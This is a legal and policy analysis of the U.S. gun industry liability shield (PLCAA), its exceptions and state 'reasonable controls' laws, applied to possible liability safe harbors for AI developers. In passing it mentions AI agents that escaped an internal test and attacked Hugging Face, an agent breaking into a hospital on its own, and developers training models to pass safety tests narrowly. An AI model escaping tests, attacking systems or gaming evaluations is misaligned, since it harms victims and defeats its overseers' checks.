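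State courts don't have to follow a federal appeals court's reading of a federal statute. After *Soto*, a victim in Connecticut could therefore have a stronger case in state court than in federal court, at least until the U.S. Supreme Court chose between the two readings. In November 2019, the Court declined to hear Remington's appeal.

Remington went bankrupt in 2020, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The families also obtained the right to publish thousands of internal company documents, which they could not have done had a judge dismissed the case at the start. But no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman, who hadn't bought the rifle himself. The settlement shows how much a claim can be worth once it gets past the shield, but it is weak evidence that the advertising caused the shooting.

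### Why Mexico lost

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, blaming them for the guns that traffickers supply to drug cartels. A trial judge dismissed the case under PLCAA, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, revived it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico on June 5, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

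Mexico's case was difficult because shops, not manufacturers, committed the clearest violations. Manufacturers usually sell to distributors, which sell to shops, and some shops knowingly sell to people who are buying for traffickers. Mexico relied on the part of the predicate exception that covers companies that aid and abet certain illegal sales. Celis (2025) observes in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)* that the complaint focused on helping others break the law rather than on independent violations by the manufacturers.

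To aid a crime, a person has to take part in it and want it to succeed, and knowing that it will probably happen is not enough. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the court that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. Mexico said the manufacturers knew that some shops were supplying traffickers and kept doing business as usual. But it hadn't plausibly shown that they gave those shops any special help, and declining to impose stricter rules on dealers was only a failure to act. Mexico also pointed to the companies' military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names, but law-abiding customers bought those too.

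Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the court didn't decide whether the manufacturers were a proximate cause of Mexico's losses. In a case where a manufacturer itself broke a sales law, a later court will have to decide how many crimes by other people can come between that violation and the injury. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the exceptions survived the ruling.

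Aiding-and-abetting claims have nevertheless become harder to bring. In late 2024, a federal judge let a suit over the 2019 shooting at a garlic festival in Gilroy, California, proceed against the American distributor Century Arms and a Romanian manufacturer because the judge thought the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. According to Bearing Arms' *Federal Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Blaming Gun Company for Mass Shooting* (2025), the same judge dismissed the suit about a year later, after the Mexico decision.

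In a separate opinion quoted in ACRU's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas raised a further obstacle. He suggested that a victim may need an earlier ruling that the company broke the law, because otherwise the company would have to answer what amounts to a criminal accusation without the protections of a criminal trial. No other justice joined him. If courts adopted this view, victims would depend on a prosecutor or regulator to act first.

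### States write laws to fit the exception

The 2008 ruling against New York City accepted statutes that expressly regulate guns as predicate statutes under PLCAA, which gave state legislators a template. New York passed such a statute in July 2021, and its sponsor wrote that it would serve as a predicate.

New York's public nuisance law bars companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through conduct that is illegal or "unreasonable under all the circumstances." It also requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep people from possessing, using or selling their products unlawfully in the state. The state, local officials and members of the public can all sue, according to Stempel (2025), in *Gunmakers lose appeal challenging New York public nuisance law*.

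About ten states had laws of this general kind by the end of 2025. Chicago had lost its first case in 2004 under judge-made nuisance law, but in a new suit against Glock it could rely on an Illinois statute. The day after the Second Circuit upheld New York's law, the City of Chicago (2025) pointed out in a court filing that the Illinois statute was similar.

The industry argued that New York was reviving suits that Congress had barred. New York replied that Congress had objected mainly to judges and juries inventing new liability, and had left legislatures free to create it openly. Both sides can cite the act, since its stated purposes include ending suits over other people's crimes and its findings include a concern that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature intended.

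New York's reading of the exception's text is more convincing, because Congress allowed suits over violations of state statutes and didn't limit them to statutes already in force. But the industry has a stronger argument about the law's purpose. Under a duty to use "reasonable controls", a jury would still have to decide what was reasonable, which brings back much of the uncertainty that PLCAA was supposed to remove.

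On July 10, 2025, the Second Circuit ruled for New York, holding that the state's law, on its face, falls within PLCAA's predicate exception. But as Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* explains, the industry had challenged the law before the state used it against any party to the case, so it had to show that the law could never be valid. That challenge fails if New York can properly sue a shop that knowingly sells to traffickers, even if PLCAA would block a suit against a manufacturer that sold only to honest shops.

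Later defendants can still raise PLCAA as a defense in their own cases. One obvious argument is that a company can violate New York's law recklessly, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation.

The industry asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, with support from Senator Ted Cruz and 76 other members of Congress. The court refused on June 15, 2026, according to the docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026). A refusal doesn't endorse the ruling, which binds federal courts only in the Second Circuit's three states. Everytown Law's *Victory for Gun Safety* reports that survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo have sued under New York's law, and that the state's attorney general has used it to sue over untraceable "ghost guns."

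Congress could end the dispute by changing the act. The June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office would widen the immunity by rewriting the act's definitions. It would also require courts to dismiss pending suits that the wider immunity covers, just as the original act required courts to dismiss pending suits in 2005.

### New Jersey's law and the ruling on magazines

New Jersey passed a similar law in 2022, and four years later no federal appeals court had decided whether it was valid. Janoski (2026) explains why in *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the firearms industry's trade association, sued soon after the law passed. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, threw the case out in 2023 because the state hadn't yet enforced the law. New Jersey then began to enforce it, and in December 2024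 it sued Glock for selling pistols that criminals could easily convert to automatic fire. When the association returned to court, a trial judge declined to consider the law's validity because state cases were under way.

On September 8, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that NSSF's challenge to New Jersey's "reasonable controls" law could proceed because NSSF itself was not a defendant in any of the state's cases. New Jersey's position would have made every challenge either too early or too late, which the judges called a "Catch-22" (quoted in The Shooting Wire, *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law*, 2026).

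The court sent the case back without deciding whether PLCAA overrides the state law. The judges did show some concern about the law's wording, asking at the June hearing what exactly "unreasonable" conduct would include (Woolston, 2026, *3rd Circ. Asks NJ To Define 'Unreasonable' Gunmaker Conduct*). If the Third Circuit eventually rules against New Jersey, its decision could conflict with the Second Circuit's and give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to take up the issue.

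Companies can also lose protection because of what they sell. In October 2026, a judge ruled that PLCAA does not cover magazines, the containers that hold cartridges and feed them into a gun (Knighton, 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*). PLCAA doesn't mention magazines, although New York's law does. A magazine maker would have to argue that its product is a "component part" of a gun. This is plausible because a semiautomatic pistol needs a magazine to fire repeatedly, but owners also buy magazines separately and swap them in seconds. The ruling doesn't settle the question for other courts. If other courts agree, victims could sue magazine makers for ordinary negligence without needing one of PLCAA's exceptions.

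### The same exception in an AI bill

An exception that refers to other laws gives whoever writes those laws some control over the shield. Congress passed PLCAA in 2005, but New York changed its practical effect in 2021 by passing a state law.

Suppose Congress enacted the White House's third-party clause and added a version of the predicate exception:

> No person may sue an AI developer for harm resulting from a third party's unlawful use of its model, unless the developer knowingly violated a state or federal statute applicable to AI safety and that violation proximately caused the harm.

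Then the hospital from the earlier example, whose systems a criminal shut down with an AI-written worm, sues the model's developer for negligence. If courts followed the gun cases, the result would depend heavily on the state's statutes:

| State statute | What the developer did | Could the suit proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| None on AI safety | Never tested whether the model could write worms | No, because carelessness alone violates no statute |
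| A general ban on unfair business practices | Advertised safeguards that it knew didn't work | Yes under *Soto*, but probably not under the Second Circuit's 2008 test |
| A duty to publish a safety plan and follow it | Knowingly skipped a test that its plan required | Yes, if the test would probably have prevented the attack |
| A duty to report serious incidents | Knowingly hid an earlier attack | Only if reporting it would probably have prevented this one |
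| A duty to use reasonable controls against unlawful use | Released the model knowing that its controls were inadequate | Probably, with a jury deciding what was reasonable |
| Strict liability for harm done with AI | Broke no rule | No, because the statute imposes no duty to violate |

A state that required "reasonable controls" would restore most of the liability the shield removed, at least when the developer knew its controls were poor. The same developer could be liable for the worm in one state and immune in another. People who want states to decide how much protection the public needs may welcome that result, but it would give developers little of the certainty they usually seek from a federal shield.

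Congress could narrow the exception by accepting only violations of federal law, but there are few federal statutes on AI safety, so victims could rarely use it. It could instead list the state laws that count, but the list would soon be out of date. A better compromise might accept violations of any state statute that sets a specific duty, such as running a named test before release, but exclude general duties to be reasonable. Developers could then know in advance what would make them lose their immunity, and states could still add requirements as the technology changed. Courts would have to decide which duties are specific enough to count.

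The drafter also has to check whether another section of the bill preempts state AI safety laws. If one does, developers could no longer violate those laws, and the exception would have almost nothing left to refer to. In its framework, the White House asked Congress to limit both state AI laws and liability for third parties' conduct, so a bill could realistically do both.

"Knowingly" also needs a definition. Courts often read it to require knowledge of the facts, not of the law, but a developer would argue that it is liable only if it knew it was breaking the statute. Under either reading, the requirement favors developers that test less, as a recklessness standard does, unless the state law requires testing.

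An exception for aiding and abetting would add little in most cases. After the Mexico ruling, a developer that merely knew some customers were committing fraud and served everyone on the same terms would probably not be aiding them. A victim's case would be stronger if the police had identified a particular account as a criminal's and the developer had then helped its owner get around the model's safeguards.

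Justice Thomas's suggestion would matter even more for AI because there are so few enforcement cases. If the hospital needed an earlier ruling that the developer broke the law, it would have to wait for a government to sue and win. A settlement in which the developer admitted nothing might leave the hospital with no case. The bill should state whether the hospital can prove the violation in its own suit.

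Copying PLCAA's limit on defect claims would hurt victims more than any of these choices. In the earlier example of a criminal who tricks a chatbot into helping him steal from a bank, the theft would count as the sole cause of the loss, so the bank's design claim would fail however weak the safeguards were. The developer would escape liability in exactly the cases the safeguards are meant to prevent.

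## Whether guns became less safe after makers were shielded

When Congress barred design suits over vaccines, the FDA was already deciding which vaccines companies could sell. No agency had similar power over guns when PLCAA ended most crime victims' claims against gun companies.

### The missing regulator

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set standards for most household goods and seek recalls of dangerous ones. Its founding law, passed in 1972, left guns out indirectly by excluding anything covered by a federal tax on firearms, shells and cartridges, according to Snopes' *Guns vs. Teddy Bears*. A gun-control group then asked the commission to ban handgun bullets as a hazardous substance, and in 1974 a federal judge held that the commission had the power to consider the request. Congress took away that power in 1976. Under the amendment, reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021),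 the commission may make "no ruling or order" restricting the manufacture or sale of guns or ammunition.

The tax doesn't cover air guns, so the commission can regulate them. In 2001 it sued to force a recall of 7.5 million Daisy air rifles. NRA-ILA (2002), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, treated the suit as a reminder of why Congress had exempted firearms. The commission settled two years later without a recall, so having a regulator doesn't guarantee results. But the commission could not have brought the same case over a pistol that fires when dropped.

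Because the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes guns, manufacturers decide for themselves whether to recall a product, and nobody knows how often guns malfunction, according to the Baker Institute's *Why the Consumer Product Safety Act Should be Modified to Include Firearms*. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, adds in *The Consequences Of Exempting Guns From Safety Regulations* that no agency can obtain the complaints customers send to manufacturers. Two bills introduced in 2026, S. 4454 and H.R. 7499, would end the exclusion (govinfo's *Consumer Product Safety Act*).

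Other rules do apply to guns, but most of them concern sales:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Federal licensing | Dealers must check buyers' backgrounds and keep records of sales |
| Federal machine-gun law | Companies can't sell new automatic weapons, or parts that make a gun automatic, to civilians |
| Federal import rules | Foreign-made handguns must earn enough points for size and safety features |
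| A section of PLCAA itself | Dealers must supply a lock or other storage device with each handgun |
| State handgun standards | In California, Massachusetts and a few other states, new models must pass tests such as surviving a drop without firing |

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers, has limited capacity to inspect them. It inspected fewer than 10 percent of dealers each year from 1979 to the late 2000s, according to *Homicide and geographic access to gun dealers in the United States*. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* reports that most dealers found breaking the rules keep their licenses.

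### Guns that fire when they shouldn't

PLCAA still allows suits over defects unless a criminal act caused the gun to fire. The longest of these disputes concerned Remington's Model 700 hunting rifle. In October 2000, a Montana woman released the safety on her Model 700 to unload it, and the rifle fired, killing her nine-year-old son. She said she hadn't touched the trigger.

Similar complaints went back decades. The engineer who invented the trigger mechanism proposed a safer version in 1948. Internal records that emerged in lawsuits showed that Remington decided against a recall in 1979, partly because it would have had to collect 2 million rifles to find an estimated 20,000 that could misfire. In 1994, a Texas jury awarded $17 million to a man who lost his foot.

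Remington introduced a new trigger in 2006, but in 2014 it recalled rifles with that trigger too, because excess glue could make them fire. That year it also agreed to settle a class action by offering free repairs on about 7.5 million guns, but denied they were defective. Owners had filed only about 22,000 claims when a judge approved the settlement in 2017.

Lawsuits exposed the problem and probably hastened the new trigger, but they worked slowly. Remington settled many cases on terms that kept its records secret, so each new family had to start again. A regulator with access to complaints might have noticed the pattern much sooner. This history is not evidence against PLCAA, because most of the delay came before the act passed in 2005 and the act did not bar these claims.

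In 2017, after tests showed that SIG Sauer's P320 pistol could fire when it hit the ground at certain angles, the company offered owners a free modification. Police officers and others have since sued, saying their pistols fired without a trigger pull, often in the holster. SIG Sauer denies that this can happen.

Juries have disagreed about whether Sig Sauer's P320 pistol is defective. In 2024, a federal jury in Georgia awarded about $2.35 million to one owner, and a Philadelphia jury awarded $11 million to another. In July 2026, a trial opened in Maine over a holstered P320 that shot a sheriff's deputy in the leg (Weidmayer, 2026, *Trial begins for Maine deputy suing Sig Sauer*), and the jury found no defect (Simpson, 2026, *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer*). In November, a federal jury in New York ruled for a police officer in another holster case, and the company plans to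 appeal (AmmoSight, 2026, *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict*). Some claims have been weak. A Georgia judge dismissed one suit after the officer admitted that the trigger had been pulled, according to SIG SAUER's *Georgia State Court Dismisses P320 Case* (2026).

A safety agency could test the pistol and publish the results. The nearest equivalent is the US military's inspection of its own versions, the M17 and M18. According to a statement from SIG SAUER (2026), the military concluded that they were safe and reliable. But those versions have a manual safety. Many civilian P320s lack one, which several plaintiffs argue is the defect.

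In 2025, New Hampshire, where SIG Sauer has its headquarters, responded to the litigation with a law that bars product liability claims based on a gun's lack of any of four features: a manual safety, a device that stops the gun from firing with the magazine out, a loaded-chamber indicator, and technology that recognizes an authorized user. People can still sue over badly made parts, and the law didn't end cases already pending. Manufacturers now have less reason to add any of the four features, and no federal regulator can require them.

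### Safety features that were slow to spread

A loaded-chamber indicator shows that a cartridge is ready to fire. In 1991, Congress's investigative agency estimated that indicators could prevent about 23 percent of accidental gun deaths. Yet only about 11 percent of pistol models on sale in 1998 had one. Manufacturers could still be sued over such omissions at the time, so PLCAA can't explain why so few models had indicators.

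The shield may have prolonged the delay, though. Since the Illinois case in which a boy killed his friend with his father's pistol, families have had little hope of winning a claim over a missing indicator if a court treats the shooting as a crime.

California tried regulation instead. From 2007, it required new semiautomatic pistol models to have a loaded-chamber indicator and a device that prevents firing without the magazine. In 2013, it also required them to stamp identifying marks on spent cartridges. Manufacturers mostly kept selling older, exempt models. By 2023, when a federal judge blocked the requirements, no new semiautomatic model had met all three. Manufacturers and gun owners blamed the stamping rule, which they called unworkable. A standard can therefore fail to change products if it exempts old models and is too strict for new ones.

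Guns that recognize their owner have had more trouble reaching the market. A 2002 New Jersey law would have required dealers to sell only such handguns once they became available, so the first working product could have ended sales of all other handguns in the state. When shops in California and Maryland planned to sell one in 2014, gun owners protested and a Maryland dealer received death threats. New Jersey repealed the mandate in 2019, and an American company began selling a pistol with fingerprint and face recognition a few years later.

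*Technologies of Violence* asks whether law could use private demand to encourage safer guns, since the industry has long innovated, most consistently in making guns more lethal. This is difficult because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. For example, a gun that a thief can't fire protects the people the thief might otherwise have used it against.

### Dealers and the supply of guns to criminals

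The best evidence that legal pressure can improve safety is about gun dealers. In November 1998, Chicago police sent undercover officers to gun shops that had sold many of the guns used in crimes, and the city sued gun companies, including dealers. According to Webster (2003), the stings caught many of the top dozen of these dealers making blatantly illegal sales, and prosecutors later charged several.

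In *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006) studied Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, after stings and lawsuits in those cities. They counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of sale. Such guns often come from straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone else. The researchers tracked these recoveries over time and compared the three cities with others that had no stings.

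After the stings in Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals there fell abruptly by 46.4 percent, with a margin of error from about 31 to 59 percent. The flow fell gradually in Detroit and didn't change significantly in Gary. It didn't change in the comparison cities at the time of the Chicago and Detroit stings.

This is good evidence that dealers respond to pressure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lawsuits. Dealers who heard about the stings had reason to fear going to prison and losing their licenses as well as having to pay damages. The evidence also concerns the supply of new guns, not the number of shootings, and criminals may have turned to older guns.

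Publicity alone may sometimes be enough to change what a gun shop sells. In May 1999, a newspaper reported that a shop near Milwaukee led the country in sales of guns later traced to crimes. The shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns the next day, and the flow of new guns to criminals in Milwaukee fell by about 44 percent. In 2003, Congress made this kind of pressure harder to apply by restricting the release of trace data.

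Dealers could still be sued under PLCAA, because its shield doesn't cover knowing illegal sales. In 2006, New York City sent investigators to gun shops in five other states, then sued 27 of the shops over apparent straw purchases. Reason's *Bloomberg's Folly*, which accused the city of entrapment, reported that 14 had settled and agreed to film their sales, have their employees trained and let the city examine their records.

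Philadelphia is pursuing a similar case. Its expert, Webster (2025), notes in *Expert Report by Daniel W. Webster, ScD, MPH* that police in Pennsylvania recovered 130 guns in 2020 that one shop had sold within the previous year, while thousands of dealers had none. Philadelphia's lawyers paid him for his opinion, and a busy shop will have more guns traced even if it is careful, but 130 was far above the figure for any other dealer in the state.

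Regulating dealers may also reduce gun trafficking. Everytown Research's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower* cites a 2009 study that found much less in-state trafficking where dealers were strongly regulated and overseen. Those places may differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

PLCAA has mainly removed pressure further up the supply chain, since manufacturers can usually keep supplying shops with bad records after the Mexico ruling.

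### Why Glock changed its pistols

A "Glock switch" is a coin-sized device that makes a Glock pistol fire automatically. The switches are already illegal for almost all civilians, but criminals can import or 3D-print them. Detectives in one Minnesota county had seized nearly 1,000, according to *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co* (O'Neal, 2026).

Chicago sued Glock in March 2024 for selling pistols that were too easy to convert to automatic fire, and New Jersey and Minnesota sued that December. In October 2025, California passed a law banning sales of easily converted pistols from July 2026. Later that month, Glock confirmed it would discontinue most of its models and replace them with a new "V" series, with internal changes that seemed intended to block the switches used for conversion. Glock described this as a simplification of its product range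 and did not credit the lawsuits or the law.

The timing suggests that legal pressure contributed to Glock's redesign, and the California law may have contributed most. A lawsuit might have forced Glock to pay damages years later, while the law threatened to close a huge market within nine months. But Glock can't have redesigned its pistols in the few weeks after the law passed, so it must have started while the suits were pending and the bill was still moving through the legislature. Ordinary customers had little reason to demand the change, since most would never install a switch.

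The new models didn't end the dispute. Maryland, Connecticut and New York passed similar laws (Post Journal, *Second amendment groups sue New York over ‘Glock’ handgun ban*, 2026), and Delaware sued Glock in October 2026 (Reynolds, *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*, 2026). Glock has sued over Maryland's ban (Knighton, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*, 2026) and over Connecticut's, which covers new pistols that people can "readily" convert. The company complained that Connecticut officials wouldn't say whether particular models broke the law (Law360, *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). A company has less reason to pay for a safer design if it can't find out whether the design is safe enough to be legal.

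Glock is in a similar position to an AI developer whose users can remove the safeguards from its model. The user modifies the model and commits the crime, but the developer decides how hard the model is to modify.

### What PLCAA did to deaths, accidents and trafficking

No published study isolates PLCAA's effect on any of these. The gun-control group Giffords blames the law for much of what followed. In *How 20 Years of Gun Industry Immunity Has Made Gun Crime Worse* (2025), the group reports that gun deaths rose 52 percent, from 30,694 in 2005 to 46,728 in 2023, while the population grew 13 percent.

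Nearly two thirds of those additional deaths were suicides. PLCAA bars suits over criminal or unlawful misuse, and suicide usually isn't a crime, so the shield is an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. Gun homicides are more relevant, but they don't follow the law's timing. There were fewer in 2014 than in 2005, and most of the later rise came in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* reports that the gun homicide rate in the median state was 3.45 per 100,000 people in 2000 and 3.92 in 2019, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PLCAA might still have kept homicides higher than they would have been without it.

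Researchers usually estimate the effect of a gun law by comparing states that adopted it at different times, but the results are often uncertain. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* examined six types of state law and found a better than 90 percent probability of fewer total gun deaths only for laws meant to keep guns away from children. PLCAA is harder to study because it took effect in every state on the same day.

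The closest attempt, *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Gius 2024), measures gun sales instead of deaths. Gius used background checks as a proxy for sales in all 50 states from 1999 to 2016, and estimated that PLCAA added about 41 checks per 1,000 people each year. The average over the whole period was 76. The increase was in handguns, with no significant change in rifles and shotguns. Gius suggested that more handguns may have led to more homicides and suicides.

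The method can't support that conclusion. Gius's model adjusts for anything that changed nationally in a given year, but PLCAA was also a national change, so the model can't separate the law's effect from everything else that happened after 2005. Background checks are also an imperfect measure, because states run many of them for gun permits. The handgun and long-gun averages in Gius's data add up to the total, so the handgun category apparently includes those permit checks.

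A better study could compare the more than thirty states that had passed their own liability shields by 2005 with the states that hadn't. PLCAA changed less in the states that already had shields, so any harmful effect should be larger in the others. But manufacturers sell nationwide and guns cross state lines, so the comparison would miss harm from weaker precautions at a factory, which would affect every state.

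Trends in accidental deaths don't show whether the shield made guns less safe either. Accidental gun deaths fell from about 1,500 in 1993 to about 790 in 2005, and the Violence Policy Center (2025) reports 463 for 2023. The decline began long before the shield and continued after it. Less hunting, better emergency care and safer storage may all have contributed. PLCAA also still allowed many defect suits, so there was less reason to expect it to increase accidents than to affect crime.

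### How far the industry's defense goes

The Shooting Wire (2026) presents the industry's view that suing a gun company over a crime is like suing a hardware store. The argument is strong when a manufacturer sells a working gun through an honest dealer. The company can't know what the buyer intends, and making it pay for every murder would raise prices for millions of people who use guns lawfully.

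Manufacturers can't control criminals, but they can choose which distributors and dealers to supply. That choice matters more when a few dealers supply many of the guns used in crimes. Manufacturers also receive some warning, because ATF often begins tracing a gun by asking the manufacturer where it went. Some criminologists doubt that stricter supervision of dealers would achieve much, since most traffickers handle only a few guns and criminals have other sources. The results in Chicago suggest that it could sometimes help, but not always, given the results in Gary.

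The industry also argues that legislatures, not juries, should set gun policy. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, a liberal member of the Supreme Court, read PLCAA in much the same way in the Mexico case. According to *Victories & Challenges* in America's 1st Freedom, she wrote that Congress had rejected using lawsuits to impose safety measures beyond what statutes required. Levin and Lytton, in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity*, agree with New York that state legislatures can still create new grounds for suing.

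Legislatures are better placed than a jury to weigh a safety feature against the interests of all gun owners. But Congress has refused to give a regulator that job, and many states have set no design standards. In those states, if courts defer to legislatures, nobody decides whether a manufacturer should make its guns safer.

In that situation, a manufacturer has reason to adopt precautions its customers will pay for, but little reason to adopt those that mainly protect strangers. A hunter will pay for a rifle that doesn't misfire, but gains almost nothing if the manufacturer stops supplying a careless shop in another state, and may resent the company for trying, as Smith & Wesson learned in 2000. Glock, by contrast, could present its redesign as a business decision while several states were threatening it with lost sales or damages.

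## Setting the conditions of a safe harbor and checking that they are met

PLCAA protects a gun manufacturer whether or not it takes care in choosing its dealers. A safe harbor for AI would protect only developers that took certain precautions, so a legislature would have to choose the precautions and arrange for somebody to check that developers take them. The legislature would also have to set the requirements high enough, since a developer that already does more than they require could cut back and still be immune.

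### Four kinds of condition

Suppose a developer wants protection from lawsuits over computer worms that criminals write with its model. In return, a legislature could require it to publish a safety plan, follow a named standard, pass an outside audit, or keep the measured risk of such attacks below a set level.

Publishing a plan is easy for a developer and lets outsiders compare its promises with its conduct. The RISE Act and SB 3444 rely mainly on conditions like this. A developer could meet such a condition with a plan too vague to break, such as one that promises to test for hacking abilities "where appropriate." It could also publish a strict plan and not follow it, and outsiders might not find out until after an attack that the plan was supposed to prevent. A bill can at least make the plan binding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers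 to follow their plans as well as publish them, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

A named standard, such as an official list of security controls, is more predictable because the developer can check the list before a release and a judge can check the same list after an attack. But companies often help write the standards that apply to them, and a developer could follow one in its public products without applying it to its internal tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. If developers that follow a standard have as many serious incidents as those that don't, the standard is probably too weak or covers the wrong things.

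An outside audit can check whether a developer follows its plan, or whether the plan is adequate. A developer with a weak plan can still pass the first check. The FRONTIER Act would therefore use both. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its plan. One that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need regular assessments of whether the plan was adequate. Developers can undermine audits by hiring a lenient auditor or limiting what the auditor sees. A regulator could catch this by having someone else repeat part of the audit.

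A limit on the risk itself would let the developer choose the cheapest way to meet it, but rare failures are hard to measure. If testers try 1,000 times to get a working worm from the model and never succeed, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 failed attempts in a row. Even then, criminals may try things the testers didn't think of, and a developer could train its model to refuse the specific requests in the test. If real users get past the safeguards more often than the testers did, the limit isn't working, but only monitoring after release would reveal that.

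### Private certifiers with a government license

Dean Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorize and oversee several private regulators instead. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of them, which would verify that the developer met "a heightened standard of care." In return, nobody could bring a tort claim against the developer over a customer's misuse of its models, so the hospital that lost its systems to a criminal's worm would have no tort claim against the developer. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would survive. The shield covers only misuse by customers, so it probably wouldn't extend to an agent that broke into a hospital on its own.

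The private bodies would examine the whole company instead of certifying each model, because developers change their models almost every week. They might check whether safeguards withstand attack, whether the company monitors for illicit requests, and whether it lets the government test models before release. Ball concedes that developers often can't monitor the use of models that anyone can download. A safe harbor that required monitoring would therefore exclude many developers of such models.

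California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan but did not pass that year. The state's attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. In its 2025 form, the bill gave a certified developer a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which is weaker than immunity. An ordinary presumption like this may add little beyond a certificate to show the jury, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. The Vaccine Act's presumption about warnings is stronger because a plaintiff may need clear and convincing evidence to overcome it. A drafter who offers a presumption should therefore say how much evidence defeats it.

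The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo verification but would give them neither immunity nor a presumption. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations" after reviewing their methods and their independence from the AI industry. Each of these developers would hire one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

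At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, who could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding.

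| | Ball's proposal | SB 813 (2025 text) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes the checkers | Government | California's attorney general | The Commerce Department |
| Can a developer decline? | Yes | Yes | Not if it is very large |
| What a developer gets for passing | Immunity from tort claims over customers' misuse | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Neither |

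The FRONTIER Act's liability shield protects the verifiers, the organizations that assess models. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. The owner of a ruined power plant could not sue even for willful misconduct, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, the law behind the COVID-19 vaccine immunity. The June draft also shielded verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The shield is probably there because verifiers may be small organizations, and few would take the work if one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt them.

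The bill's safety standard is more doubtful. It treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the agent in the worked example brought $500 million in benefits. Read literally, the standard would let the developer spend nothing on safety, because the expected harm would be only $100 million. Yet a $50 million program would prevent $80 million of that harm. A stricter standard would also require every further precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

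These terms may change. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Certifiers that compete on leniency

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier that finds too many problems may lose customers. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found this pattern in a 2013 study of about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Private garages ran the tests, and those with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

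A liability shield could make the problem of lenient certifiers worse. A developer that stays liable has some reason to want a strict certifier, because a warning might save it from a huge judgment. If a certificate brings immunity, the developer mainly needs the certificate and has less reason to care how strict the certifier is. Ball's plan therefore needs stronger protection against lenient certifiers than the FRONTIER Act does, although competition between certifiers is central to his plan.

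Supporters expect the government's licensing power to keep verifiers honest. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organizations while letting the government revoke a license when a verifier's work fails in practice. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but also a reason to protect themselves with long lists of minor faults. And because catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could stay in business for years before a model it had verified failed.

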